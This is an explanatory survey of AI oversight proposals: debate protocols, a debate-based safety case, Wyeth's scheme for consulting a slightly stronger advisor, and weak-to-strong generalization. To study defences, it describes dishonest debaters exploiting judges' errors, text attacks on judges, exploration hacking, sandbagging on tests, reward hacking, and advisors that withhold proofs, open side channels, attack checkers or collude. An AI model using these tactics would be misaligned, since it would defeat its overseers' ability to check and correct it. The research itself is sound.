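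One example is a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that quickly.

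### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by requiring a debater to write out its reasoning in full, in steps that a person could judge with careful analysis. The opponent points to a wrong step, and a person rules on it. In the example with 1,000 steps, the opponent could now find the false one by checking them all, so a dishonest debater can no longer rely on a claim that nobody can evaluate.

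The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a task takes T steps and S units of memory, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T and the judge needs time proportional to S log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. For a task of a million steps, an honest debater does about 20 times the work of the task itself, up to a constant factor. The paper also extends the approach to human judgements that vary at random.

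In this protocol, the honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, as long as the honest debater can carry out the original task and predict how people would judge each step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of training a model to draft contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would need to see only a fixed number of sentences from each contract, whatever its length, but the model must be able to produce all the reasoning behind the contract. A model that wrote software would have to document how and why every part of its code worked. The 2025 paper calls this requirement a significant sacrifice, because the original kind of debate let the debaters discuss a small part of an argument without writing out the rest. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also says that the 2023 work solved only limited classes of problems, and that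 the promise of splitting up highly complex problems remained in doubt.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, one debater, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, now says how likely each of them is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A person judges the last claim directly. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it gains in proportion to the size of the error, and if it was wrong, it loses.

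Consider the flawed 1,000-step argument again. The estimator gives each block of 100 steps a 90% chance of being sound. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is, so it picks a block and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the block is sound and the prover gains 0.1. Once in ten the block contains the mistake and the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing. The estimator can give 99% at the next level and 99.9% at the last, with the same result. It can also say that the overall conclusion is almost certainly false, and the prover cannot show that any of these numbers is unreasonable. The prover therefore pays for not knowing where its own argument fails. (In the full protocol, the prover's gains in the early rounds depend on the estimator's next set of estimates, and human judgement enters only at the end.)

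Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. An honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win against any estimator, but only under two further assumptions. It must know the answer to every smaller claim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts produce only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then:

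chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, someone would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If an argument has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a separate 1% risk of error in each part can add up to a 10% risk overall. With 100 such parts, ρ is 100. The protocol therefore suits scientific evidence, where many findings support the same conclusion, better than a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate the result.

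The protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge cannot tell a fragile argument for a true answer from an obfuscated false one. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to give useful answers, but its protection against false answers does not depend on them.

The guarantee may require a lot of accuracy and computation in practice. An honest prover can count on an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, so even small errors by the estimator could hide the difference between honest and dishonest provers. The proven upper bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Real systems might need much less work, but nobody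 has proved this. Three researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, fixed it by changing the definition of stability, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### How many judgements debate needs

Human time is scarce, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read from the question and the debaters' statements to decide correctly.

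Take a calculation made up of a million simple operations, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that operation, which takes about 20 bits, and then checks the claimed result against the two inputs, which takes three more. For a calculation with s operations, the judge therefore needs at most:

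log₂(s) + 3 bits

If the answer to a million-bit question depends on every bit, the judge must read at least about 20 of them. Each bit it reads lets it choose between at most two places to look next, so a judge that reads 20 bits has at most about a million places it could look.

The main theorem shows that for every problem debate can solve efficiently, including those in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate about 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. The theorem allows a larger multiple of the logarithm. If the original judge's program took n³ operations on an n-bit question, the formula would still give only about 63 bits for a million-bit question.

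But deciding one bit can take a person a long time. A specialist could need days to decide whether an experiment is relevant to a safety claim, compared with seconds to check a simple operation. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the flaw in any obfuscated argument. The paper leaves open whether so few queries would be enough with realistic debaters.

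### Judges with systematic errors

All these proofs also assume that the human judge cannot be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that when a problem is split into smaller questions, some of them will remain hard to judge, and experts will disagree about them. It argues that splitting still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than they would judge the whole.

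*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes in a simpler setting with one AI prover. A person accepts a claim only after it passes several checks, each with a known chance of letting a false claim through. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes the person more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If a true claim has a 99% chance of passing each check, it has about an 82% chance of passing all 20.

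In debate, a dishonest debater may look for the judge's mistakes and exploit them, which is called judge hacking. Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge is wrong about ten of them. The judge is 99% accurate, but a dishonest debater that can steer the debate towards one of those ten claims may win every time. Protocols that need very few human judgements are especially exposed to judge hacking because a single wrong ruling can decide the debate.

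Carro and colleagues report that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a remedy. Suppose three judges in the example above are each wrong about 1% of claims, independently of one another. As with voting among assistants, a majority is then wrong about only 0.03% of claims, so roughly three debates in four would contain no claim on which the liar could mislead the jury. Shared errors would remove this protection. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, and Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims that a debater could reach.

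The evidence on juries is preliminary. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of groups of people rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when they voted after a debate, with more weight given to confident members' votes. Juries of AI models did not improve significantly, and enlarging them from three to seven members did not reliably help. When the members were copies of one model with the same false belief, majority voting did not correct it. But the debaters in these tests argued for fixed statements and did not search for the jury's weak points.

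### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The case makes four claims: the agent has become good at debate, this skill means it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use because training continues, and its work can tolerate some errors.

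The second claim depends most heavily on the judge. If the agent can win by exploiting the judge's errors, a high win rate may show only that it is good at exploiting them. The judge can be much less able than the agent, but must usually recognise a flaw when the other debater points it out. A bias that the agent can exploit repeatedly would undermine the case, while occasional random mistakes would matter less because the fourth claim already allows for some errors.

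The sketch also has to deal with exploration hacking, in which a model influences its own training through the behaviours it tries or avoids. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for testing debate with methods from cognitive science, reports that Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping one debater fixed while training the other to find flaws in its answers. This could expose flaws that a judge would have missed, but it doesn't help if the judge still prefers the wrong answer after hearing about the flaw.

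### Whether people should read these debates at all

Some critics think that people should not read arguments between systems far more capable than they are. A debater might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, or into ignoring whatever the other debater says next. Training a system to be as convincing as possible also sounds like training it to deceive.

Irving and colleagues accept that a strong, misaligned system might be able to attack the judge through text. They doubt that one short sentence would be enough, so they propose keeping statements short, which gives the opponent a chance to point out the attempt and win. They also considered rewarding both debaters for being honest together, but rejected this because the two could agree on the same lie. Early attacks might be easy to notice, for instance if a debater suddenly began to win whenever it spoke first. But Irving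 and colleagues acknowledge that this would not protect against a system that waits until its first attack is certain to succeed.

The reply assumes that the judge still listens to the opponent after the attack has begun. Some computer programs have faults that let an attacker take control of the machine with a single message, so a warning in the next message comes too late. If people have similar weaknesses, the opponent's warning would not help, even if it were true.

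A debate could allow either debater to tell the judge to stop reading, and the judge would then have to pick a winner without reading the rest. If the debater who stopped the judge won 25% of the time, a debater who attacked the judge would still win 75% of the debates in which its opponent noticed the attack. If stopping the judge usually won the debate, debaters would do it whether or not there was an attack.

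Developers can reduce how much people have to read. In the original proposal, a model trained to predict human judgements scores most of the training debates, and after training the system can answer without a debate. In the 2023 protocol, users accept an answer unless the second model objects. But a system in training can exploit a model that stands in for the human judge, just as it can exploit a person. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores for mathematics learned to score higher without solving the problems correctly. Training with debate reduced this problem. People would still have to judge some debates to keep the stand-in accurate, and as the debaters improved, these people would have to judge arguments from systems increasingly more capable than themselves.

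## The view that a principal should consult only a slightly stronger advisor

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, proposed that a person should take advice only from an AI slightly more intelligent than they are, and should follow strict rules about which advice to use. He developed the proposal, called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, with Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents. The principal becomes more capable by taking advice (augmentation), under rules that have to work even if the advisor is hostile (adversarial robustness). A new model then learns to imitate the principal and advisor together (distillation).

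The scheme draws heavily on amplification, which Wyeth considers unstable. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested that Wyeth's scheme gets the extra ability from an ordinary training method rather than a team of assistants, and that developers deliberately stop this method early although it could produce a system of any intelligence. Wyeth agreed. The advisor is therefore more capable than the principal from the start, and the principal depends on the rules for protection. Wyeth also calls it “an insane idea” to let people read debates between superintelligent systems.

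### One round of the scheme

Developers begin with a principal whose values they endorse, who in the first round is a person. They train an advisor slightly more intelligent than the principal and reward it for advice that the principal can use. The two communicate through a protocol, which should ensure that the advice does no harm in expectation: on average, the principal ends up no worse off than without it. The developers then record what the pair does and train a model to imitate it. This model becomes the principal in the next round and gets a new, stronger advisor:

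P[t+1] = Imitate(Consult(P[t], A[t]))

In this scheme, unlike Christiano's, a copy replaces the person after the first round, so a copying error could change the goals the scheme is supposed to serve.

Wyeth and Demski started from the observation that people can get better at making decisions without giving up what they care about. Someone who studies decision theory, or has longer to think, usually expects to benefit by their own standards. Wyeth argues that if researchers understood why, they could try to make an AI system more intelligent in the same way. One reader of the proposal disagreed because he had freed himself from state propaganda and now had quite different aims.

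The first advisor could be another person with access to a language model. It may be hard to train a language model that is slightly better than a person at everything, because language models' abilities are so uneven. Wyeth would also accept an advisor that is weaker than the principal in some respects.

He considers the simpler plan of making a faithful digital copy of a human researcher and running it ten times faster. He finds this promising but worries it would be too slow, since competitors could probably build models that are just as fast and more intelligent.

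### Why a small gap might be safe

Wyeth believes he could safely take advice from someone in a box who was exactly as clever as him but thought 1.5 times as fast. Checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it, and he could ignore whatever he couldn't check. The person in the box would still have a reason to help as long as they shared some interests.

He doesn't claim that this would work with a much stronger advisor. A principal can ignore uncheckable advice only if they recognise it as uncheckable, and a far more intelligent advisor might write an argument that seems easy to check but contains a subtle trick. It might also exploit a fault in the checking software that the principal couldn't have imagined. When the gap is small, the principal has a better idea of what the advisor can do and can rule out more of these attacks.

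Wyeth expects that a wiser principal could tolerate a larger capability gap, which he thinks of as a ratio. If the gains from each round multiply, a principal who can safely use an advisor 1.5 times as capable would need about 17 rounds for a thousandfold improvement, while one who can safely use an advisor twice as capable would need about ten. Intelligence may not multiply this neatly, but a slightly better protocol could save many rounds.

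### Two gambles

Wyeth illustrates this kind of rule with two bets. In the first, the principal can take $6 for certain or enter a draw in which one of ten numbers is picked at random. Each number is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The principal wins $10 if the third binary digit of the input that produced the drawn number is 1, and nothing otherwise.

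The principal can't reverse the function, so without advice, each number is as likely to win as to lose as far as the principal can tell. The draw is then worth 5 dollars on average, so the principal should take the 6 dollars instead. Each number has a one-in-ten chance of coming up, so each one the principal knows to be a winner adds one dollar to the average value the draw is guaranteed to have.

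Now suppose the advisor can reverse the function and reveals the inputs behind seven of the numbers, all of them winners. The principal can check each input by running the function forwards, without having to trust the advisor. Even if the other three numbers all lose, the draw is worth:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 dollars

The principal should enter the draw. If the advisor reveals only five winners, however, the principal can't safely treat the other five numbers as coin tosses, which would make the draw worth 7.50 dollars. The advisor may have reversed those numbers too and kept quiet because they lose. A hostile advisor could speak up only when exactly five numbers win, and then reveal all five. A principal who entered the draw each time would give up 6 dollars for a bet worth 5.

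Wyeth's rule is therefore to assume the worst about anything the advisor could have worked out but did not show. He and Demski call this cryptographic pessimism. The rule can lose the principal money. If eight numbers win and the advisor reveals only five, the principal turns down a draw worth 8 dollars but still gets the 6 dollars available without advice. The rule protects the principal only on average, since a principal who enters with seven known winners may still have a 30% chance of getting nothing.

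In the second bet, the numbers come from two different functions. The advisor can reverse the function behind the first five. The principal can show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the function behind the other five is too hard for the advisor to reverse. The advisor again reveals that the first five numbers are winners. This time it cannot have kept quiet about the others because they lose, since it doesn't know whether they do. The principal can treat them as coin tosses, and the draw is worth:

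0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.50 dollars

The principal knows no more about the last five numbers than before. The five winners are now enough to justify the bet only because the principal knows what the advisor could not have done. Under the same rule, even four would be enough:

| Winners the advisor reveals | Value if it could have checked all ten | Value if it could have checked only the first five |
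|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.00 | $5.50 |
| 4 | $4.00 | $6.50 |
| 5 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| 6 | $6.00 | Not possible |
| 7 | $7.00 | Not possible |

The principal needs four winners instead of seven when it knows a limit on the advisor's power. This is the main reason in Wyeth's scheme to prefer a slightly stronger advisor to a much stronger one. A much stronger advisor could reveal more, but the principal would have to be suspicious of everything it left out.

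The principal must be right about the limit on the advisor's ability. If the advisor can secretly reverse the harder function too, it can choose to reveal the first five winners only when the last five numbers all lose, and the draw is again worth 5 dollars. The principal must also know where the numbers came from. If the advisor supplied them, it could have chosen losing inputs and run the function forwards, without having to reverse it.

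Wyeth hasn't worked out a general theory of when to be pessimistic. He wants a consistent way of assigning probabilities to unfinished calculations that becomes pessimistic exactly when an adversary might have chosen which results to show. He thinks this is probably connected to infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them.

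### An advisor that can only prove what it is asked

In the bets, the advisor chooses which inputs to reveal. Wyeth would start by giving the advisor less freedom. The principal writes down a mathematical statement, and the advisor tries to prove or disprove it. A proof-checking program reports whether the result is valid, and the principal never reads the proof. A consistent mathematical system can't contain both a proof and a disproof of the same statement, so the advisor can only choose whether to answer, which gives it one bit of influence per request.

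Wyeth imagines the advisors locked in a room, where they receive theorems and return proofs that are verified automatically. One reader responded with a thought experiment about bringing down a hostile alien civilisation that reads only valid mathematical proofs. The reader suggested that a sender whose mathematics was a thousand years ahead might find a proof that harmed its readers. Another participant replied that this sender could choose which proofs to send, whereas Wyeth's advisor can't choose which theorems to prove and nobody reads its proofs. The reader agreed that this made a huge difference. Over 100 requests, the advisor controls at most 100 bits. If it could also choose each theorem from a list of a million, it would control about 20 more bits per request. Wyeth thinks an advisor would have to be vastly more intelligent than people to do harm with 100 bits, if it could do so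 at all.

But an advisor can mislead by withholding proofs. Suppose the principal is choosing between two designs for the next protocol and asks for a proof that each one is secure against a certain attack. Both designs are, but the second has another weakness that the principal hasn't thought of. The advisor proves the result for the second design and stays silent about the first. The principal then picks the second design, which is worse, even though everything the advisor has proved is true.

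Wyeth suggests asking for proofs of a carefully chosen sequence of statements, so that silence has less effect on what the principal does next. The principal could also treat silence as no evidence, although this may not help if they must choose one design and have a proof for only one. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a follow-up from September 2025, Wyeth warns that a superintelligent system could withhold proofs in a pattern that misleads people about its intelligence or about which theories of alignment are correct. The system might also attack the proof checker or send information through side channels the designers never intended. For example, if the principal can see how long each proof takes, the advisor can communicate by varying the delay.

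Wyeth's other safeguard is to train the advisor using a score based on how much its advice is guaranteed to help, instead of how many theorems it can prove. In the first bet, revealing seven winners would earn a score of 1 because it guarantees a dollar more than the safe choice, and revealing five would earn nothing. An advisor that hid winners would lose points, so training should gradually remove the habit. Wyeth sees this partly as an ordinary engineering problem, since machine-learning engineers already work on getting models to score as well as they can. However, an advisor could still prove everything it can during training and start withholding once the principal relies on it.

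### Using a weaker advisor to prepare for a stronger one

It is not obvious how a slightly stronger advisor could help a principal deal with a much stronger one. The weaker advisor might prove that a certain kind of advice is safe, but the stronger one could supply the same proof along with the advice. The weaker advisor helps only if the principal can safely ask it for things that would be dangerous to ask the stronger one for. Wyeth lists five possibilities, starting with the least ambitious.

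The principal can practise working with a system that produces formal proofs. The advisor can also look for security faults in the software that the next protocol will use. For example, if the principal already trusts a slow proof checker, the advisor could prove that a faster one is equally secure. It could also test the new protocol by attacking it and looking for side channels.

The third use is to let the advisor design the next protocol, within limits, and prove that it is safe. Wyeth would not ask this of a superintelligent advisor, which might propose a protocol that is formally safe but leaves a side channel open. A fourth possibility is to accept heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to believe something without proving it. This would let the principal use far more advice, but when to trust such arguments is, in Wyeth's view, an open research problem.

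Last, the advisor might teach the principal to reason better, which would help the principal with many problems, including the design of later protocols. Wyeth thinks doing this properly would require an account of how philosophy makes progress, which nobody has. Bad advice about how to reason would also be especially hard to undo, because it would affect how the principal judged all later advice.

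When the scheme is repeated, the original principal and the first advisor together decide when to consult a stronger advisor, and all three decide when to consult the next. Wyeth thinks this would be safe if the principal was very careful, fully understood the mathematics behind the protocol and was a good person to begin with. He would run the scheme with many principals in parallel so that no small group gained too much power.

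### Whether a protocol can rule out harm

One reader called the guarantee against harm completely impractical because harm depends on human values, which are too complicated to prove useful theorems about. The reader thought the shortest description of those values might be the human genome, at nearly a gigabyte.

Wyeth replied that the protocol never has to describe anyone's values. The theorem should work for any principal and guarantee that using the advice does not leave them worse off by their own standards. In the bets, what the principal wants the money for doesn't matter. He clarified that he is looking for guarantees that hold on average, because nobody can prove everything that will follow from a piece of advice.

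This answers the objection about values, but another reader pointed out that the protocol also needs facts about the world. To prove that real advice is harmless, someone would need either a perfect model of what will happen or a proof that the advisor means well. The rules of the bets state exactly how much each digit is worth, but few real decisions have such exact rules. An advisor might prove that a molecule binds to a virus in a computer model, and the principal would still not know whether the drug is safe. In response, Wyeth proposes studying which kinds of advice reliably help people pursue their goals, and he hopes to extend the method from strict proofs to weaker evidence. He acknowledged that most of the mathematics, including the design of the protocols, still had to be done.

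### Byrnes on imitation and learning

Byrnes's main objection is to the imitation step. He thinks general intelligence is largely the ability to figure out how to do things one doesn't yet know how to do. Imitation can capture what a person knows at one moment, but he doubts it can capture how they learn over weeks and months. If so, the first copy would be much less capable than the pair it replaced, and the scheme could not recover the loss.

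He illustrated the problem with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stop its training at an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and train a second model on records of every stage of its improvement. They then freeze the second model and ask it to keep improving by itself. Byrnes is confident that it would not reach 3,500. A player rated 2,500 would win about one in 300 games against a player rated 3,500.

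Wyeth agreed that today's models could not do this, but thought a future imitation learner could if it had access to the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. He also argued that systems that can't cope with new situations are not very dangerous, so imitation should be good enough by the time the scheme is needed. Byrnes replied that other methods might reach that level of ability before imitation does. AlphaZero could learn Go by playing against itself even if nobody had ever played the game, whereas a program that learns by imitation would have no one to imitate.

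Developers could start with an imitator and add another method that lets it keep learning, but then the argument that pure imitation is safe would no longer apply. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program trained to copy people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth therefore wants a system trained only to imitate people, but over much longer periods, so that it copies how they learn as well as what they know. No one knows yet whether such a system is possible to build.

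If nobody can make imitation work, the scheme would lose its later principals but could keep its advisors. Wyeth thinks most of the plan would still work, though more slowly and with less capability, although it might stop working beyond a certain level.

Wyeth also relies on imitation being safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and rejects them all. Hutter is one of Wyeth's academic advisers. By September 2025, Wyeth was less confident than Cohen and Hutter. He suspected that imitation with very large neural networks is unsafe by default, partly because of Yudkowsky's argument that imitating someone closely can take more ability than that person has.

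### Collusion between advisors

An early advisor might help a later one take control of the principal. It could recommend a protocol with a hidden weakness, or lead the principal into a situation where consulting the stronger advisor seems to be the only way out. The stronger advisor might promise it a share of the gains in return.

Byrnes pointed out that the advisors might not need to bargain if they all had the same misaligned goal, since each would then have its own reason to help the others. Wyeth thinks a shared goal is very unlikely because developers would train each advisor separately. He also expects bargaining to be difficult, since a weaker advisor would probably be at a disadvantage once both had escaped and would have little reason to trust the stronger one's promise. But separately trained advisors could develop similar goals if their developers used much the same data and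 methods.

The protocol must therefore guard against collusion regardless of the advisors' goals. Wyeth would not let advisors send messages to one another, especially not in plain text, or let one design the next protocol unsupervised. He considers advice about later protocols especially open to attack and suggests strict rules about which proposals the principal may read. These precautions would greatly slow each round.

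### Overshooting, and Wyeth's later doubt

Developers might make the advisor much more intelligent than they intended. Wyeth considered this a far greater danger than making it too weak. He called for rigorous tests of its abilities, better theory about how fast neural networks learn, and tools for examining what happens inside them.

Testing an advisor's capabilities before use may not be enough. Byrnes noted that an advisor that keeps learning becomes more capable as it works. Nobody can know how good it will be at cybersecurity until it has studied the subject for a long time, and it may have new ideas during a consultation. An advisor could also deliberately underperform on a test. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth finds it very hard to imagine how anyone could verify that a boxed advisor is no smarter than expected, or prove that any given level of intelligence is safe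 for real tasks.

He later added a note to the original proposal saying he now doubted it was workable by itself. The problem lies in the limit on computation that the second bet relies on. Developers can restrict how much a language model computes while it answers, but a huge amount of computation has already gone into training it. Allowing the model only one second per answer gives little protection if most of the necessary computation happened during months of training. Similarly, someone who has spent a year building a table of common passwords and their encrypted forms can look up many encrypted passwords at once, so limiting their time on each one does little to limit what they can break.

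The deeper difficulty, which Wyeth explains in *Paradigms for computation*, is that a trained neural network resembles a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations, more than a short program that someone wrote and understands. For any problem, some circuit can answer every question up to a given length, because it can contain a giant table of answers. To be sure that an advisor can't solve a problem, the principal would have to show that no circuit of the advisor's size can. Mathematicians have hardly any general results of this kind. Wyeth thinks some small circuits may do surprising things for reasons that mathematicians will not understand for hundreds of years.

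The principal could sometimes get around this by choosing new random numbers after the advisor's training ends. Websites similarly protect passwords by adding random characters, which make tables prepared in advance much less useful. This works for artificial puzzles like the bets, but a question about a drug or a security fault may closely resemble something the advisor saw in training, and the principal can't replace it with a random one.

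Wyeth thinks a solution would need a strong theory of how the things a model learns in training affect what it can later work out in use. He still regards the proposal as an easier version of the alignment problem, and one that theorists could make progress on.

Even before he had these doubts, Wyeth estimated about a 25% chance of catastrophic failure if everyone carried out the scheme correctly. Spread evenly over ten rounds, this would be just under 3% per round. His main worry was that the copied principal might go insane from poor copying, isolation or harmful advice. He thought such a failure was reasonably likely while the system was still close to human level, when people might be able to recover.

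### What became of the proposal

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes doing without a separate advisor. Developers would train a model from scratch to imitate one person, using detailed measurements of the person's brain to make their actions easier to predict. The measurements would become increasingly out of date as training continued, so the model would have to predict the person's choices instead of reading off ones already made. The finished copy could run faster than the original. Developers would not have to measure the gap with a potentially hostile advisor, but the scheme would depend entirely on the imitation that Byrnes had questioned.

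Wyeth has also become less convinced that the mathematics behind the bets is central to safety. In November 2025 he argued that people's uncertainty about neural networks is mostly ordinary scientific uncertainty, which experiments can reduce. He thought a general theory of uncertainty about unfinished calculations would be roughly as hard as the major open problems of computational complexity. Judging by their titles, none of the posts he published between July 2025 and August 2026 presents a theorem about safely consulting a slightly stronger advisor.

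In a comment on his March 2026 post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth said the closest thing he had to a plan was a system that avoids doing too much damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals. Two months later, in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, he argued that a system probably has to act and see how a person responds to learn what that person wants, but that a system competent enough to do this may also be able to interfere with attempts to correct it. He expects that a misaligned superintelligence that could choose its own messages to people would send highly manipulative ones.

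Wyeth still works with a form of pessimism. In July 2026 he helped launch AIXI Labs, a safety research group named after a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Part of its work builds on Michael Cohen's research into cautious versions of that agent and aims to make practical AI systems safer. Cautious agents of this general kind assume the worst about actions they haven't tried, much as the principal in the first bet assumes the worst about numbers the advisor did not reveal.

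## The view that a strong system can learn more than its weak supervisor knows

Wyeth's principal ignores any advice it cannot check. Other researchers think the weaker party may not need to check or understand the answer, because the stronger system may already know it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone trains it for a particular job. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that if a model can write complicated code, it should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to get the model to use that knowledge. A supervisor who marks some programs wrongly can still show that marks are for working code and not for tidy comments.

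In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels (the answers attached to training examples) and outperforms the supervisor.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this the ceiling, and measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

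performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 78%. The student has gained 18 of a possible 30 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover nothing. The measure is relative, so the student in this example recovers most of the gap but still gets 22% of questions wrong. Calculating it also requires the correct answers, so nobody can do so for problems that people can't solve.

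The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of questions about language, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Developers use such predictions as the reward in RLHF.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
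|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% for some small gaps, near zero with the weakest supervisors | Recovery falls |
| Preferred chatbot replies | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

The effect of the capability gap varied by task. On language questions, a very weak supervisor still helped a very strong student, but in chess the method worked well only across small gaps. The method did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

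They also looked for signs that the student already represented the right answers. They fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, using correct answers. The probes were right 72% of the time on average, compared with 82% when the researchers trained the whole model on correct answers. Probe accuracy rose to 78% when they first trained the model on the weak supervisor's labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the activations, although the researchers still needed correct answers to fit the probe.

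### Whether the student learns the mistakes too

The main objection is that training rewards the student for agreeing with every label, including the wrong ones. In the example above, if the student is right wherever its supervisor is right, it has corrected 18 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and copied the other 22. With more training, it might copy all 40.

A strong system is more likely to learn more than its weak supervisor knows if the supervisor's mistakes are random than if they are systematic. Random errors tend to cancel out, as they do in human ratings, but the system can learn systematic ones, such as accepting every false answer that sounds confident. People make many systematic mistakes, so a superhuman system trained on their judgements might learn to report what a person would believe instead of what it knows. Theorists call such a system a human simulator.

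Burns and colleagues found that students copied their supervisors to some extent, agreeing with them more often than the supervisors were right. When the capability gap was large, students often improved and then got worse before finishing a first pass through the training examples. On language questions, stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that point.

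Their first reply to the objection is that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues could also reduce copying further by rewarding the student for confidence in its own view. In the simplest version of this method, the training target is a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

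Suppose α is 0.5 and the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but the student leans towards true. The student's verdict counts as 100%, so the target becomes 65% and training favours "true". With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this change raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method depends on the student being right when it disagrees with the supervisor, because it also strengthens the student's confident mistakes.

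The experiments may overstate how well the method works, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. The student models had no particular reason to have learned how a small language model goes wrong, while a future system trained on human writing will have learned a great deal about how people do, so it may copy human errors much more easily. The students' training data also probably included people discussing similar questions and giving correct answers, and knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to bring out.

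Burns and colleagues partly answered this second worry by having AlexNet, an early image classifier, label pictures for a student model that had learned from images without labels. The student did much better than AlexNet, so it had not needed to see people classify images first. The experiment does not address the first worry, because nobody had taught the student to predict AlexNet's errors either.

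The 2023 work also did not use its students as a source of reward. A student that predicts preferences accurately on ordinary replies could still make errors that another model could exploit when trained on its rewards, as in judge hacking.

### What researchers have found since

The basic effect also appears in other models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with eight billion, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to increase the effect failed. The researchers relabelled the training examples with the student's own answers and trained a fresh copy of the student on them, but this brought no consistent gain. They expect that repeating this process many times would lead the student to whatever distinction was most natural to it, even if that wasn't the one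 they wanted. The confidence method did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but this could be due to chance.

Much of the later work tries to explain why the student doesn't simply copy its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which the student improves because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Other explanations rely on the student's greater capacity, on training rules that discourage complicated patterns, or on stopping training before the student learns the errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) instead studies a student of the same kind as its supervisor, trained without stopping early, and examines how many examples the supervisor labels.

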